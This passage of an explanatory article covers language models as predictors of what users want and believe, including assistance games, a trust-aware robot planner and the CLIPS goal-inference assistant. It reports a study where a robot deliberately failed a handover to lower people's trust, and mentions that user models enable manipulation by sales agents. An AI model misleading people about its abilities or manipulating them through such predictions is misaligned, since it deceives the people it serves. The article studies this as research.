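# Large language models as models of the people they assist

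## What a model of the user is and why an assistant needs one

A user model is the part of an AI assistant that predicts what the person it works for wants, believes, will do or will approve of. Online shops and search engines have long made such predictions from clicks and purchases. Assistants built on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, can also use these predictions to write to other people, spend money and change plans.

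Suppose a traveller tells her assistant to get her to Madrid for Thursday's conference, and the assistant has her calendar, her card and permission to buy. It finds a direct flight at six on Thursday morning and a cheaper one, with a stop, that lands the night before. To book without asking, it has to predict whether she values a direct flight more than the savings. It also has to predict what she believes, since she may think the conference opens at noon when it opens at nine. And it needs to know whether she would board the early flight or cancel it, and whether she would accept the assistant moving a dinner with a colleague to make room for the trip.

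*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), a survey, separates explicit preferences, which a user states and an agent can apply directly, from implicit ones, which the agent must infer from behaviour or context. Current assistants are weak at both. According to Hao, Mehri and colleagues (2026), in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents*, most keep no lasting user model, so people repeat the same preferences every session. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, tested language models on 1,300 preferences from 100 invented users and found that the models followed preferences less well when users expressed them more indirectly and when the preceding conversation was longer.

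Even when a user says plainly what she will do, an assistant has to weigh the statement as evidence, because she may not do it. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used records of 42 people playing a repeated game in which two players do well by cooperating but each gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. Players could talk with their AI opponent before every round. When players announced a move they had not yet made in that game, they kept to it 40 per cent of the time. Eight language models predicted these decisions. They gave the announced move a probability of 0.13 without the conversation and 0.69 with it. The game rewards bluffing, and a traveller has little reason to bluff her own travel assistant, so the size of the error may not carry over.

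### The definition

Zhang and Soh (2023), in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, give a definition that covers all of these cases. It uses three variables: the present situation s, the history of the interaction h, and the relevant property of the person z. The user model is the probability distribution p(z | s, h), which gives the probability of each possible value of z given s and h. The property can be an action or a mental state (a belief, a feeling, a judgement, or the degree of trust in a robot). For the traveller, s includes the flights on offer, and h includes her earlier trips and messages. To get the distribution from a language model, Zhang and Soh write s and h as text, add a question with a fixed list of answers, and read the probability the model gives each answer.

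An assistant needs the whole probability distribution over what the user wants because its decision depends on how likely it is to be wrong. Suppose booking the right flight without asking saves a traveller ten minutes, and booking the wrong one makes her spend an hour on the phone. If the probability that she wants the early flight is 0.7, the expected value of booking it (the minutes saved or lost in each case, weighted by probability and added up) is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 60, a loss of 11 minutes, so the assistant should ask. If the probability is 0.95, the expected value is a gain of 6.5 minutes, so it should book. An assistant that kept only its best guess would book in both cases, because the early flight is the more likely choice in each.

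### Forward and inverse models

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes two directions of inference that cognitive scientists distinguish. A forward model predicts what a person will do from her goals and beliefs, and an inverse model infers those goals and beliefs from what she did. An assistant booking the traveller's flight needs both, because it has to infer her tastes from past trips before it can predict which of today's flights she would choose.

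The standard forward model treats people as Boltzmann-rational: they choose better options more often, without always choosing the best. If option j has utility Uⱼ for the person, the probability that she chooses it is

P(j) = exp(β·Uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(β·Uₖ)

where the sum runs over all the options. The parameter β sets how reliably she picks the best one. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows her choice of the best option becomes nearly certain. With two options, one of which is better by 1 unit of utility, β = 1 gives the better option a probability of 0.73, and β = 3 gives it 0.95. Liu and colleagues use the version with β fixed at 1, which goes back to the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, keep β as a quantity about which the assistant can itself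 be uncertain, and write the formula with costs in place of utilities.

Bayes' rule turns this forward model into an inverse one:

p(u | c) = p(c | u) · p(u) / p(c)

Here u stands for the person's utilities and c for the choice she made. The assistant starts with a prior p(u) and multiplies it by the forward model p(c | u), the probability that someone with those utilities would have made that choice. It then divides by the overall probability of the choice so that the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

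Suppose the assistant starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the traveller values a direct flight 1 unit more than a cheap one with a stop, or 1 unit less. She books a direct flight. With β = 1, the probability that she prefers direct flights rises from 0.5 to 0.73, and a second direct booking raises it to 0.88. If the direct flight had been the only one on sale, the assistant would have learned nothing from her booking, because she would have made it whichever kind of flight she preferred.

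An error in the forward model causes an error in the inference. An assistant that assumes β = 3 will be 95 per cent sure of her taste after one booking and more than 99 per cent sure after two. If her β is actually 1, those bookings are much weaker evidence than the assistant takes them to be. A single choice cannot correct the mistake, because the formula uses only the product of β and the difference in utility, so someone with a strong preference who chooses carelessly can look the same as someone with a weak preference who chooses carefully.

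Words can be evidence of a person's plans, just as actions can. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of a person who asks "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are several red keys. Their assistant considers the plans she might have, uses a language model to score how probable her sentence would be under each, and combines these scores with the evidence of where she has been walking.

### Cognitive and social content

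The property z has two parts, which require different kinds of knowledge. The cognitive part covers how a person reasons, what she believes and what she chooses. Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building machines that learn and think with people*, want a machine partner to understand a person's goals, plans, "(possibly false) beliefs" and limited resources, such as time, memory and attention. If the traveller wrongly thinks the conference opens at noon, an assistant that leaves out false beliefs will take her interest in a flight that lands at eleven as a sign that she does not mind missing the first sessions.

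The social part concerns norms, trust and politeness. It includes whether moving the dinner was presumptuous, whether the colleague deserved an apology, and whether the traveller will let the assistant handle her calendar again. Predictions about norms are harder to mark as right or wrong. An observer can check whether the traveller boards the early flight, but people disagree about what is presumptuous, and a good prediction has to reproduce that disagreement. In one of the datasets that Zhang and Soh used to test language models for robots, 15 people rated how appropriate a robot's action was in each scene, on a scale from 1 to 5.

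In practice the two parts mix. Zhang, Ma and colleagues had data on people playing against five AI opponents, each prompted to talk and play with one dominant personality trait. People cooperated in 70.6 per cent of rounds with the agreeable opponent and 54.5 per cent with the extraverted one, though the payoffs were the same. The language models predicted 64.5 and 63.1 per cent, which is close to the average but misses the effect of the opponent's personality. This matters for an assistant because it is also an AI that people interact with, and its own manner can affect what they do.

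### Assistance games

The assistance game is the usual formal account of an assistant that does not know what its user wants. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues define it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) as a game in which a human and a robot receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on the human's goal, encoded as a quantity θ that only the human observes. The robot sees the state of the world and the human's actions, and keeps a belief about θ. Because the payoff is shared, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee, not to want coffee for itself. Both do better the more the robot knows about θ, so the robot has a reason to ask questions and the human has a reason to teach it.

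An example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows why the user model matters. A human makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and a robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52 and the robot initially treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A human who works as if no robot existed makes two paperclips, because they are worth slightly more. The robot concludes that θ is above one half, 0.75 on average, and makes 90 paperclips, which brings the total value to 47.8. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot takes θ to be one half and makes 50 of each, and the total is 51. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that acting efficiently as if alone is not always the best way to behave in front of a robot that learns by watching. They advise designers to expect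 users to act differently in front of such a robot, and a user model fitted to people working alone will be wrong about users who do.

In an assistance game, what the robot comes to believe after an action depends on the whole policy, the rule for acting in every situation, that it ascribes to the human. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence as a distinctive feature of such games. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a related problem. An assistant that treats its own behavior as evidence may infer, from having done nothing so far, that the human has a goal she needs no help with.

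Finding the best pair of policies for a human and an assistant is intractable in general, so designers usually fix a user model in advance. This leaves a planning problem for the assistant alone, still under uncertainty about the goal, for which approximate methods exist. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) instead lets both sides learn, giving efficient procedures by which a human and an assistant can improve together over repeated rounds. However, the human must follow a prescribed procedure too. If an assistant's users don't follow one, the quality of its help depends on the user model that the designer fixed.

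### Where the user model comes from

A designer can write the user model by hand, as with the Boltzmann formula, or fit one to data on people. Zhang and Soh note that hand-built models rely on strong assumptions and are hard to extend to real settings, while learned models need large amounts of human interaction data, which is slow and expensive to collect.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (*AssistanceZero*, 2025) compared the two approaches in an assistance game in a version of Minecraft, where a person builds a house and the assistant does not know the plan. They trained two hand-specified models by reinforcement learning to build as efficiently as possible, one of them approximately Boltzmann-rational. They trained others to imitate 18 recorded sessions by five people, and then combined imitation with planning. The table gives each model's cross-entropy with the actions of real people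 building alone, and the share of the house finished after ten minutes. Cross-entropy is higher when a model gave lower probability to what people did.

| Model of the builder | Cross-entropy (lower is better) | House finished after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, approximately Boltzmann-rational | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising, with search | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
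| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward-maximising builders predicted people badly and worked too fast. The imitators predicted single actions best, but their small errors accumulated until they fell far behind. The combination came close to people in both its actions and its pace. Real players rated the help of an assistant trained with it 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for a human expert. Recordings of five people were enough for a game with one kind of task, but nobody has comparable recordings for everything that a general assistant might do.

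Language models look attractive as models of users because their training text may already contain a record of how people behave. People write down what they wanted, what they did about it and how they felt when somebody else got it wrong. Zhang and Soh reason that a model trained on so much human text has conceivably captured elements of human behaviour, and that one could then use it zero-shot, with instructions alone, without collecting more data.

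The first reason for doubt is that the same text may make people look more rational than they are. Books, news articles and blog posts are edited, and Liu and colleagues point out that editing removes mistakes and bad reasoning. Writers also describe other people as they understand them, and psychologists have found that we expect one another to be more rational than we are. Liu and colleagues did find that language models overestimate how rationally people choose. The error is hard to notice in a model's output because readers share the expectation. Collins and colleagues would rather have engineers build explicit models of a person's beliefs and goals than hope that an understanding of people emerges from training for other purposes. Their proposal allows language models as components, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built their assistant that way, using a language model to judge the wording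 and a hand-built planner for the rest.

### Three uses of a language model

The simplest way to use a language model as a model of the user is to query it. The assistant, or a program around it, describes the situation and asks what the person will do, feel or find acceptable. Zhang and Soh did this for robots, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues did it for players of their game. The answer can also be used for purposes other than the user's. Collins and colleagues warn that models of people also make it easier to mislead, surveil or manipulate them. For example, a sales agent that can predict which offer a customer will accept uses that prediction to benefit the seller.

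Researchers can change the model itself by fine-tuning it on records of what people did, which means training it further so that its predictions move closer to those records. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz did this with a collection of more than 13,000 choices between gambles. Language models were attractive because they reduced the need to collect human data, and fine-tuning brings some of that need back.

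A language model can also play the user, writing the user's side of a conversation with an assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues propose using this to bring assistance games to chatbots. They would prompt one model to act as a person with a task, perhaps after fine-tuning it on real chats, and train the assistant through conversations with it. Developers already use language models as stand-ins for users when evaluating conversational agents. Answering a query takes only one response, but a simulated user has to stay plausible over many turns, and its mistakes are harder to catch. Zhang, Ma and colleagues observe that such evaluations score what the simulated user says, and there is no later action to check it against.

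## Asking a language model how a person will react, and planning on the answer

In 2023 Zhang and Soh built a complete system in which a language model predicted how a person would react to each thing a robot might do, and a planning program then chose the robot's actions as if the predictions were right. They used text-davinci-003, a large model from OpenAI, and FLAN-T5, a smaller one that anyone can download. Far stronger models have since replaced both, so the scores show what models could do at the time. The method still works with any language model whose answer probabilities are available.

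### From a scene to a plan

Suppose a robot and a person are clearing a table, and the robot is about to reach for a wine glass. The person can let it go ahead or take the glass herself. The robot needs to predict which she will do.

A program first describes the situation in a text prompt. The prompt contains what a human participant in the experiment would learn, such as the rules of the task and the features of the robot. It then lists what has happened so far and names the action the robot is considering. It ends with a multiple-choice question about whether the person will intervene (A) or stay put (B).

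A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it gives every possible next token a probability. The labels A and B are one token each, so the program can read the probability of each answer directly. If the model had to write the answers out in full, the probability of an answer would be the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and longer answers would tend to have lower probabilities because of their length. Rating scales work the same way, with numerals as labels. The models produced an answer not on the list in fewer than 3 per cent of cases, and Zhang and Soh counted these as errors.

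Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.35 to A, that the person will step in, and 0.65 to B, that they will stay put. The robot treats 0.35 as the actual chance that the person will step in. A language model's training doesn't guarantee that this is sensible, because the model learned to continue text. The 0.65 may reflect how stories about helpful robots usually go as much as how many people would stay put. Only a comparison with what real people do can show whether the probabilities are usable.

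The planning part treats the task as a Markov decision process, a standard description of a task in terms of situations, actions and payoffs, in which the next situation depends only on the present one and on what the robot and the person do. Finding the robot's best actions requires the person's policy, which nobody knows, and Zhang and Soh put the language model's probabilities in its place. The value of a situation s, meaning the total payoff the robot can expect from there on, is then

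V(s) = maxₐ Σ_b p(b | s, a) · [ r(s, a, b) + γ·V(s′) ]

Here s is the current situation, a is the robot's action, b is the person's reaction, and p(b | s, a) is the language model's prediction. The payoff for that turn is r, the next situation is s′, and γ discounts later payoffs. Because the prediction depends on what the person has already seen, s has to include the history. Value iteration solves the equation by starting from arbitrary values and recalculating them until they stop changing. The robot then takes the highest-valued action in each situation.

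For example, suppose the person would let the robot take the glass with probability 0.4 at the start, and 0.65 after she has watched it remove three bottles. The robot earns 3 points if it removes the glass and nothing if she steps in. Reaching for the glass first has an expected value of 1.2 points and reaching for it last 1.95, so the planner starts with the bottles. The robot earns her trust without being told to, because the language model predicts that her reaction will change.

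Zhang and Soh computed their plans in advance, which is feasible when a task lasts only a few turns, because the number of possible histories multiplies with every turn and each history requires separate queries to the language model.

### How well the predictions matched people

Zhang and Soh tested the language models' predictions on three datasets before using them to plan. MANNERS-DB, a collection of robot manners with 15 raters per scene, supplied 800 test cases set in simulated homes. The raters looked at pictures, while the models got text that listed the people in the room and the distances in metres. In the 189 Trust-Transfer cases, people rated how far they trusted a robot with three tasks, watched it succeed or fail at two others, and rated their trust again. The models had to predict the second rating. The 1,954 SocialIQA test questions are about people in short everyday stories,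 not robots, and cover why those people did something, how they felt or what happens next.

Each dataset already had a published model trained on it, and Soh helped develop the one for Trust-Transfer. The language models received no training examples. The table gives the errors, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Error measure | text-davinci-003 | FLAN-T5 | Purpose-built model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
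| MANNERS-DB | Root mean square error, ratings from 1 to 5 | 0.737 | 0.739 | 0.764 |
| Trust-Transfer | Mean absolute error | 0.158 | 0.211 | 0.159 |
| SocialIQA | Share of wrong answers | 0.278 | 0.181 | 0.340 |

The large model matched or beat the purpose-built ones on all three. The SocialIQA result is the least impressive, since the large model was about 500 times the size of BERT-large, the model it beat. On robot manners, text-davinci-003 agreed with the majority of raters 73.3 per cent of the time about whether an action was acceptable, compared with 73.6 per cent for the average human rater.

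However, a robot that plans on a distribution also needs to know how far people differ. Zhang and Soh measured this with entropy, which is higher the more evenly a distribution spreads its probability. They divided the entropy of the model's prediction by the entropy of the human ratings, so that 1 means the same spread. If people divided evenly over four ratings and a model put all its probability evenly on two of them, the score would be 0.5. On MANNERS-DB, text-davinci-003 scored 0.645 and FLAN-T5 1.281. (The breakdown by type of scene gives text-davinci-003 0.467 and 0.586, which cannot average to 0.645, so one of these figures is probably wrong. All of them are well below 1.)

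The large model therefore predicted more agreement than there was, and the small one predicted less. Entropy doesn't depend on where on the scale the probability lies, so Zhang and Soh also measured how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn the prediction into the human ratings. FLAN-T5 was closer to people by this measure (0.151) than text-davinci-003 (0.189), and the purpose-built model was closest (0.145). Text-davinci-003 had a slightly better average error than FLAN-T5 but predicted disagreement less accurately, and a robot that relies on it will underestimate how often somebody objects.

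Language models still give a narrower range of answers than people do. *InterSocialBench* (Xu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people and seven recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, what a companion robot should do in 210 household scenes. Each model answered as 16 different personalities, instead of having its token probabilities read. With equal numbers of answers, people made an average of 4.68 different choices per scene, and the models averaged between 2.06 and 3.46. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, because 16 invented personalities are not a sample of the public.

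On a larger dataset, a language model no longer tied with a purpose-built model. In *GRACE*, Doğan, Ozyurt and colleagues (2024) adapted Zhang and Soh's code to an extended MANNERS-DB with 3,000 scenes and three kinds of robot. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at 0.34, compared with 0.42 for a small neural network trained on the dataset. Each scene had about three human raters instead of about 15, which made the average ratings noisier, but this put both predictors at a disadvantage.

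### Personal space and wording

The overall scores on robot manners combine very different results for different actions. When the robot was to carry small objects, text-davinci-003 agreed with the majority of raters in 96 per cent of cases. It agreed in 56 per cent for vacuuming and 52 per cent for mopping, little better than chance. In nearly all of its errors on these two tasks, the model predicted that people would accept the cleaning when they did not.

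Vacuuming and mopping are the most intrusive of the actions, and whether people accept them depends on where those people are standing. Zhang and Soh checked the failures by hand and found 56 scenes in which the robot would clearly clean inside somebody's personal space. When they asked both models directly whether the robot's working area intruded on anybody's personal space, both got all 56 wrong. text-davinci-003 got 15 right when it had to write out its reasoning before answering (chain of thought). In one of the remaining failures, it wrote that the nearest person was 0.53 metres away and that the robot would clean an area of 2 metres, but answered that the robot would not intrude.

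The score of zero out of 56 somewhat overstates the weakness. Zhang and Soh chose these scenes because a model had already failed on them, and the right answer was "yes" in every one, so a model that habitually answered "no" would miss them all. But the example with the distances shows a real failure, because the model had both numbers and drew the wrong conclusion.

The wording of the prompt caused a different error. On Trust-Transfer, FLAN-T5 mostly predicted that people's trust would not change, whatever they had seen the robot do. The prompt presented the earlier ratings as questions with answers, then asked the same question again. Zhang and Soh suspected that the model was copying the earlier answer, as if the earlier pairs were worked examples. When they rewrote the ratings as plain statements ("The participant rates their trust ... as 5 out of 7"), FLAN-T5's error fell from 0.211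 to 0.165, close to the purpose-built model's 0.159. The error of text-davinci-003 barely changed, from 0.158 to 0.159.

FLAN-T5 seemed to understand trust poorly mostly because of how the prompt was laid out. Anyone who uses a language model this way has to test several wordings against data on real people, which reduces how much data collection the model saves.

Asking a model to reason before it answers does not always improve its predictions. In *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?*, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2024) repeated three earlier studies of people's reactions to robots, using language models in place of the participants. GPT-4's ratings correlated strongly with people's in two of the studies, but chain of thought made the match worse. The researchers suggest that such ratings rest on intuition rather than strict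 logic. Reasoning also makes it harder to read probabilities from the model. Once a model has reasoned its way to an answer, it often assigns the final label a probability close to 1, so a program has to ask the question many times and count the answers to estimate the distribution.

### Two planning studies

Zhang and Soh first tried the full system on a simulated version of the table-clearing task. The table holds three plastic bottles, a fish can and a wine glass. The person gains 1 point when the robot removes a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. If the person stays put and the robot fails, the person loses nothing for a bottle, 4 points for the can and 9 for the glass. If the person steps in, the score does not change. The robot never fails, but the person does not know that. A person who wants the most points should let the robot take the glass only if they think it will succeed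 more than 75 per cent of the time.

The comparison was with Trust-POMDP, a planner that Soh and other researchers built in 2018 around their own model of human trust. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the best version of the text-davinci-003 planner averaged 6.17 points out of a possible 8, the same as Trust-POMDP. With both planners, the simulated person took the glass away from the robot in 35.2 per cent of runs. In the best version, the language model predicted whether the person would trust the robot with the object, instead of what she would do, and the prompt recorded after each turn whether her trust had risen. Without those changes, the planner averaged 6.14. The FLAN-T5 planners averaged between 5.94 and 6.10.

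A tie with a specialised planner is a good result for a method that needed no data on trust, but it is limited evidence. The people in the test were simulated with code from the earlier trust study, so the result shows only that the method agrees with that study's model of people. It was also hard to do badly at the task, since the worst language model planner earned only 4 per cent less than the best.

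The other study had 65 human participants. A robot arm passes a dirty spatula, egg whisk, pair of scissors and knife to a person at a sink. Each time, the person can let the robot pass the object or fetch it herself. A good handover, with the clean handle towards her, earns 1 point, and a bad one loses 1. She doesn't know that the robot always drops the knife, which ends the game and loses 10 points. The robot therefore does best if she trusts it with everything except the knife. It can also fail on purpose by offering the dirty end of a utensil.

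Under the basic plan, the robot passed the spatula, whisk, scissors and knife in that order and never failed on purpose. The plan based on text-davinci-003 also began with the spatula and the whisk. If the person accepted both, the robot then deliberately failed to pass the scissors, because the model predicted that she would otherwise trust it with the knife. Under this plan, 9 of 32 people let the robot pass the knife, compared with 21 of 33 under the basic plan. The mean return was −1.88 under this plan and −4.24 under the basic plan, a narrowly significant difference (p = 0.042).

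Deliberately botching the scissors is worthwhile on points, though whether a robot should mislead people about its abilities is a separate question. The failure turns a gain of 1 into a loss of 1, a difference of 2 points, while a dropped knife loses 10. The failure is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a dropped knife by more than 20 percentage points. Of the 20 people who saw the robot botch the scissors, 2 still let it pass the knife, compared with 14 of the 15 who saw it succeed with the scissors under the basic plan.

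When the new plan failed, it was usually because the language model predicted people's trust in the robot in general, while they were judging whether it could grip a particular object. Five people fetched the whisk themselves. The model interpreted this as distrust of the robot and predicted that they would also refuse the knife, so the robot offered the knife next. All five accepted it, explaining that the knife had a handle like the spatula's, which the robot had managed, while the whisk's handle was shorter and looked harder to pass. The two people who accepted the knife after the botched scissors similarly explained that scissors are a different shape. These seven people account for most of the nine dropped knives.

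The experiment cannot show that the language model was needed. The basic plan ignored trust and included no deliberate failures. Zhang and Soh did not test a planner with a hand-built trust model or a fixed rule to deliberately fail one handover before the knife, and either might have done as well. The participants also watched recorded videos and played for points, and people may be more careful when a real robot arm is holding out a knife.

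### Small changes to the scenario

A user model should change its prediction when something relevant changes, and only then. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this with 20 short scenarios in which a person watches a robot act, and a language model has to predict how the robot's behaviour will look to that person. In one scenario, the robot can take a block to either of two places, and it picks the block up and steps left. The model has to predict whether the observer would find this legible, meaning that she can tell where the robot is going. In other scenarios, it has to judge whether the behaviour would match her expectations, whether she could foresee the rest of the plan, or whether the robot was hiding its goal.

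On the original scenarios, GPT-4's answers were close to those of 100 human participants. Verma and colleagues then added one sentence to each scenario, stating that the observer cannot see the robot. The right answer became "Can't say", which they offered as an option. GPT-4 chose it in 1 of 20 scenarios. They also tried adding details that should make no difference, such as a label on the robot reading "Not a Legible Agent", and GPT-4's accuracy fell for all four kinds of question.

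To check that people cope with such changes, Verma and colleagues showed 20 participants a video of a real robot performing the block scenario. When they blurred the robot, 75 per cent chose "Can't say". When they put a label on the robot in print too small to read, 85 per cent still found the move legible, compared with 90 per cent for the plain video. They also gave frames from the blurred video to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. In three of four runs, it answered that it could not see the robot but still called the robot's move legible.

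The failure with the hidden robot matters for assistance because an assistant predicting how the traveller will react to a changed flight has to take into account whether she has seen the change. But the comparison with people is weak. People saw only one of the altered scenarios, on video, while GPT-4 worked from text and gave one correct answer out of 20. The text may also have been confusing, because the instruction to imagine being the observer came just after a description of everything the observer could not see.

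The answer key is also questionable. In one of the original scenarios, the robot tucks in its arms and lowers itself before it moves. According to the key, an observer would find this unnecessary, but only 30 per cent of participants did. Across the five scenarios about matching expectations, participants agreed with the key 44 per cent of the time on average. If the task is to predict people, the key was wrong in those cases.

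Verma and colleagues also asked GPT-4 the same question ten times and counted it as a failure when the answer switched between yes and no. They used a setting that makes the model's word choice as random as possible, so some switching was bound to happen. If people are divided on a question, a mixture of answers can even be correct for a user model like Zhang and Soh's.

### Robot studies since 2023

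Language models have spread quickly in robotics, but few published studies seem to have repeated the full sequence of predicting a person's reaction and then computing a plan from the prediction. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies of robots that use language models and describes the research as largely exploratory, with widely differing set-ups and measures. It lists the reliability of the models' understanding among the open problems.

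A common shortcut is to ask the language model for the robot's action directly. Sasabuchi, Wake and colleagues (2025) did this in *Plan-and-Act using Large Language Models for Interactive Agreement* for a robot that must decide whether to approach a person or leave her to what she is doing. They found that the prompt had to include the robot's current action, and that good timing required a follow-up question about when to consult the model again. Success rates reached 90 per cent in their four test scenarios.

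Asking the model directly what to do is simpler and needs no payoffs or value iteration, but it hides the prediction of how the person will react. When their robot offered the knife to someone who had refused the whisk, Zhang and Soh could trace the mistake to a particular wrong prediction. If a model only outputs "offer the knife", nobody can tell whether the mistake was in predicting the person's reaction or in estimating how bad it would be if the knife were dropped.

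The spatial errors have persisted, at least into the models of 2025. In 2024, showing a model pictures instead of a text description made things worse, even though text with distances in metres is an awkward way to present a room. Wachowiak and colleagues gave the vision version of GPT-4 frames from the videos their human participants had watched, and it could not even describe half of the scenes correctly.

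*SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o4-mini, on 60 scenes from robots moving through crowds. The 4,968 questions covered where people were, how they were moving and whether they were interacting with the robot. The models saw a sequence of images and an overhead map, with each pedestrian numbered. At least five people answered the questions for each scene, and every model agreed with them less often than a simple rule-based program did.

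Newer results are similar. *Can Vision-Language Models Assess Proxemic Risk from Egocentric Robot Images?* (Rudas and Kuzmenko, 2026) had three very small models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, sort 1,243 images from a robot's camera into four levels of danger according to how close people were. All three did about as well as random guessing, and further training on 200 images barely helped. On general spatial questions, which don't concern how robots should behave around people, *SpatiaLab* (2026) reports that the best model it tested, GPT-5-mini, scored 41 per cent and people scored 65 per cent when they had to answer in their own words. None of these tests includes the strongest models of 2026, which may do better.

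In *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions* (2026), language models that had taken part in conversations as the robot gave valid ratings of engagement but failed systematically on feelings such as strangeness. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), a review, notes that models miss social context outside the camera's view. It recommends that robots keep track of their uncertainty about a social situation instead of settling on one interpretation. Zhang and Soh used a probability distribution for this purpose.

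Zhang and Soh concluded that language models are best used for task-level predictions, such as whether someone will trust a robot with a glass, and that a separate model should handle distances, shapes and movement. The success of a rule-based program in Munje and colleagues' crowds supports this division. For example, a robot can measure whether its mop will reach someone's feet, then ask the language model how that person is likely to feel about it.

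## Inferring what the user wants and believes

Zhang and Soh's table-clearing robot only had to predict whether a person would trust it, because her values were already known. Most assistants also have to infer the person's goal from what they say and do. Designers can leave much or little of that inference to a language model.

### Scoring an instruction against possible plans

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built an assistant called CLIPS (cooperative language-guided inverse plan search), which uses its language model for one narrow task. They tested it in a puzzle game where a human wants one of four coloured gems, often behind locked doors. A key opens one door of its own colour and then disappears. The assistant can fetch keys and open doors, but it cannot pick up gems. It receives the map, the human's moves so far and an instruction, such as a request for "the red key" when there are three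 red keys.

For each gem, a planning program works out how the two players could reach it together at low cost. It picks out the actions in the plan that are worth mentioning, such as handing over a key, and combines up to three of them into a command in a formal notation. The language model, which has 18 sample translations in its prompt, then estimates how probable the human's exact sentence is as an English version of that command. Adding this up over all the commands that could come from a plan gives P(u | g), the probability of the utterance u if the goal is g. Bayes' rule combines it with the evidence of the moves a:

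P(g | a, u) ∝ P(g) · P(a | g) · P(u | g)

The sign ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose that the human needs a red key for the yellow gem and a different red key for the blue one, and no red key for the other two. With invented numbers, and all four gems equally likely at the start, the calculation looks like this:

| Gem | Probability of her moves | Probability of her sentence | Product | Final probability |
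|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Blue | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Green | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | under 0.01 |
| Red | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | under 0.01 |

Her words nearly rule out two of the gems but don't show whether she wants the yellow or the blue one. Her moves make yellow more likely. In the version of this problem that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested, CLIPS picked up the key that led to the yellow gem. An assistant that took her words literally might have brought one of the other two red keys instead.

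CLIPS then takes the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals that are still possible, so it can often help without knowing which gem the human wants. In one problem, the human asks it to unlock a red door without saying which of the two she means, and it opens the one that leads to both of the likely gems. In another, she asks for one red key but needs two, and it collects both.

The table gives results for 30 problems in the gem game. A hundred people solved 15 problems each, judging which gem the human wanted and how the robot should help. Precision is the share of chosen actions that were right.

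| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Precision of help | Correlation with people's inferences about the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Human participants | 0.67 | 0.83 | – |
| CLIPS, using only the instruction | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| CLIPS, using only the moves | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
| Literal reading of the instruction by a language model | – | 0.58 to 0.65 | – |
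| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, had to do the whole task by itself and did little better than guessing among four gems, which would score 0.25. It saw a still picture of the end of each episode, while the human participants watched an animation. Its score is weak evidence about newer models. Comparing CLIPS with its cut-down versions is more informative, because it shows that actions and instructions each add information the other lacks. In 25 problems set in a simulated household, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from the instructions alone and 0.25 from the actions alone.

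This accuracy takes a lot of work by the designer, who has to supply the map, the planner and a list of possible goals (4 in the game and between 6 and 12 in each household scenario). CLIPS checks every goal and command in turn, which becomes impractical when there are many, and nobody could list everything a traveller might want from a trip. CLIPS also can't ask her questions. To score the sentences, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used base models, which have only learned to continue text, because later training to follow instructions can make a model's probabilities overconfident.

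Both players always see the whole map, so the human in this game never has a false belief. CLIPS assumes that she has the same information it does when it infers what she wants.

### Writing the user model in sentences

In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) have a language model write its own hypotheses about the user instead of relying on a list of goals. Their program takes in any record of what a person does on a computer, including screenshots, notifications, saved files and emails. For each new observation, the language model explains what the user seems to be doing and writes one or more propositions about the user, each with a confidence score. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the model might infer that the user is invited to a friend's wedding, with a confidence of 1.0, and needs to buy or rent a suit, with a confidence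 of 0.4.

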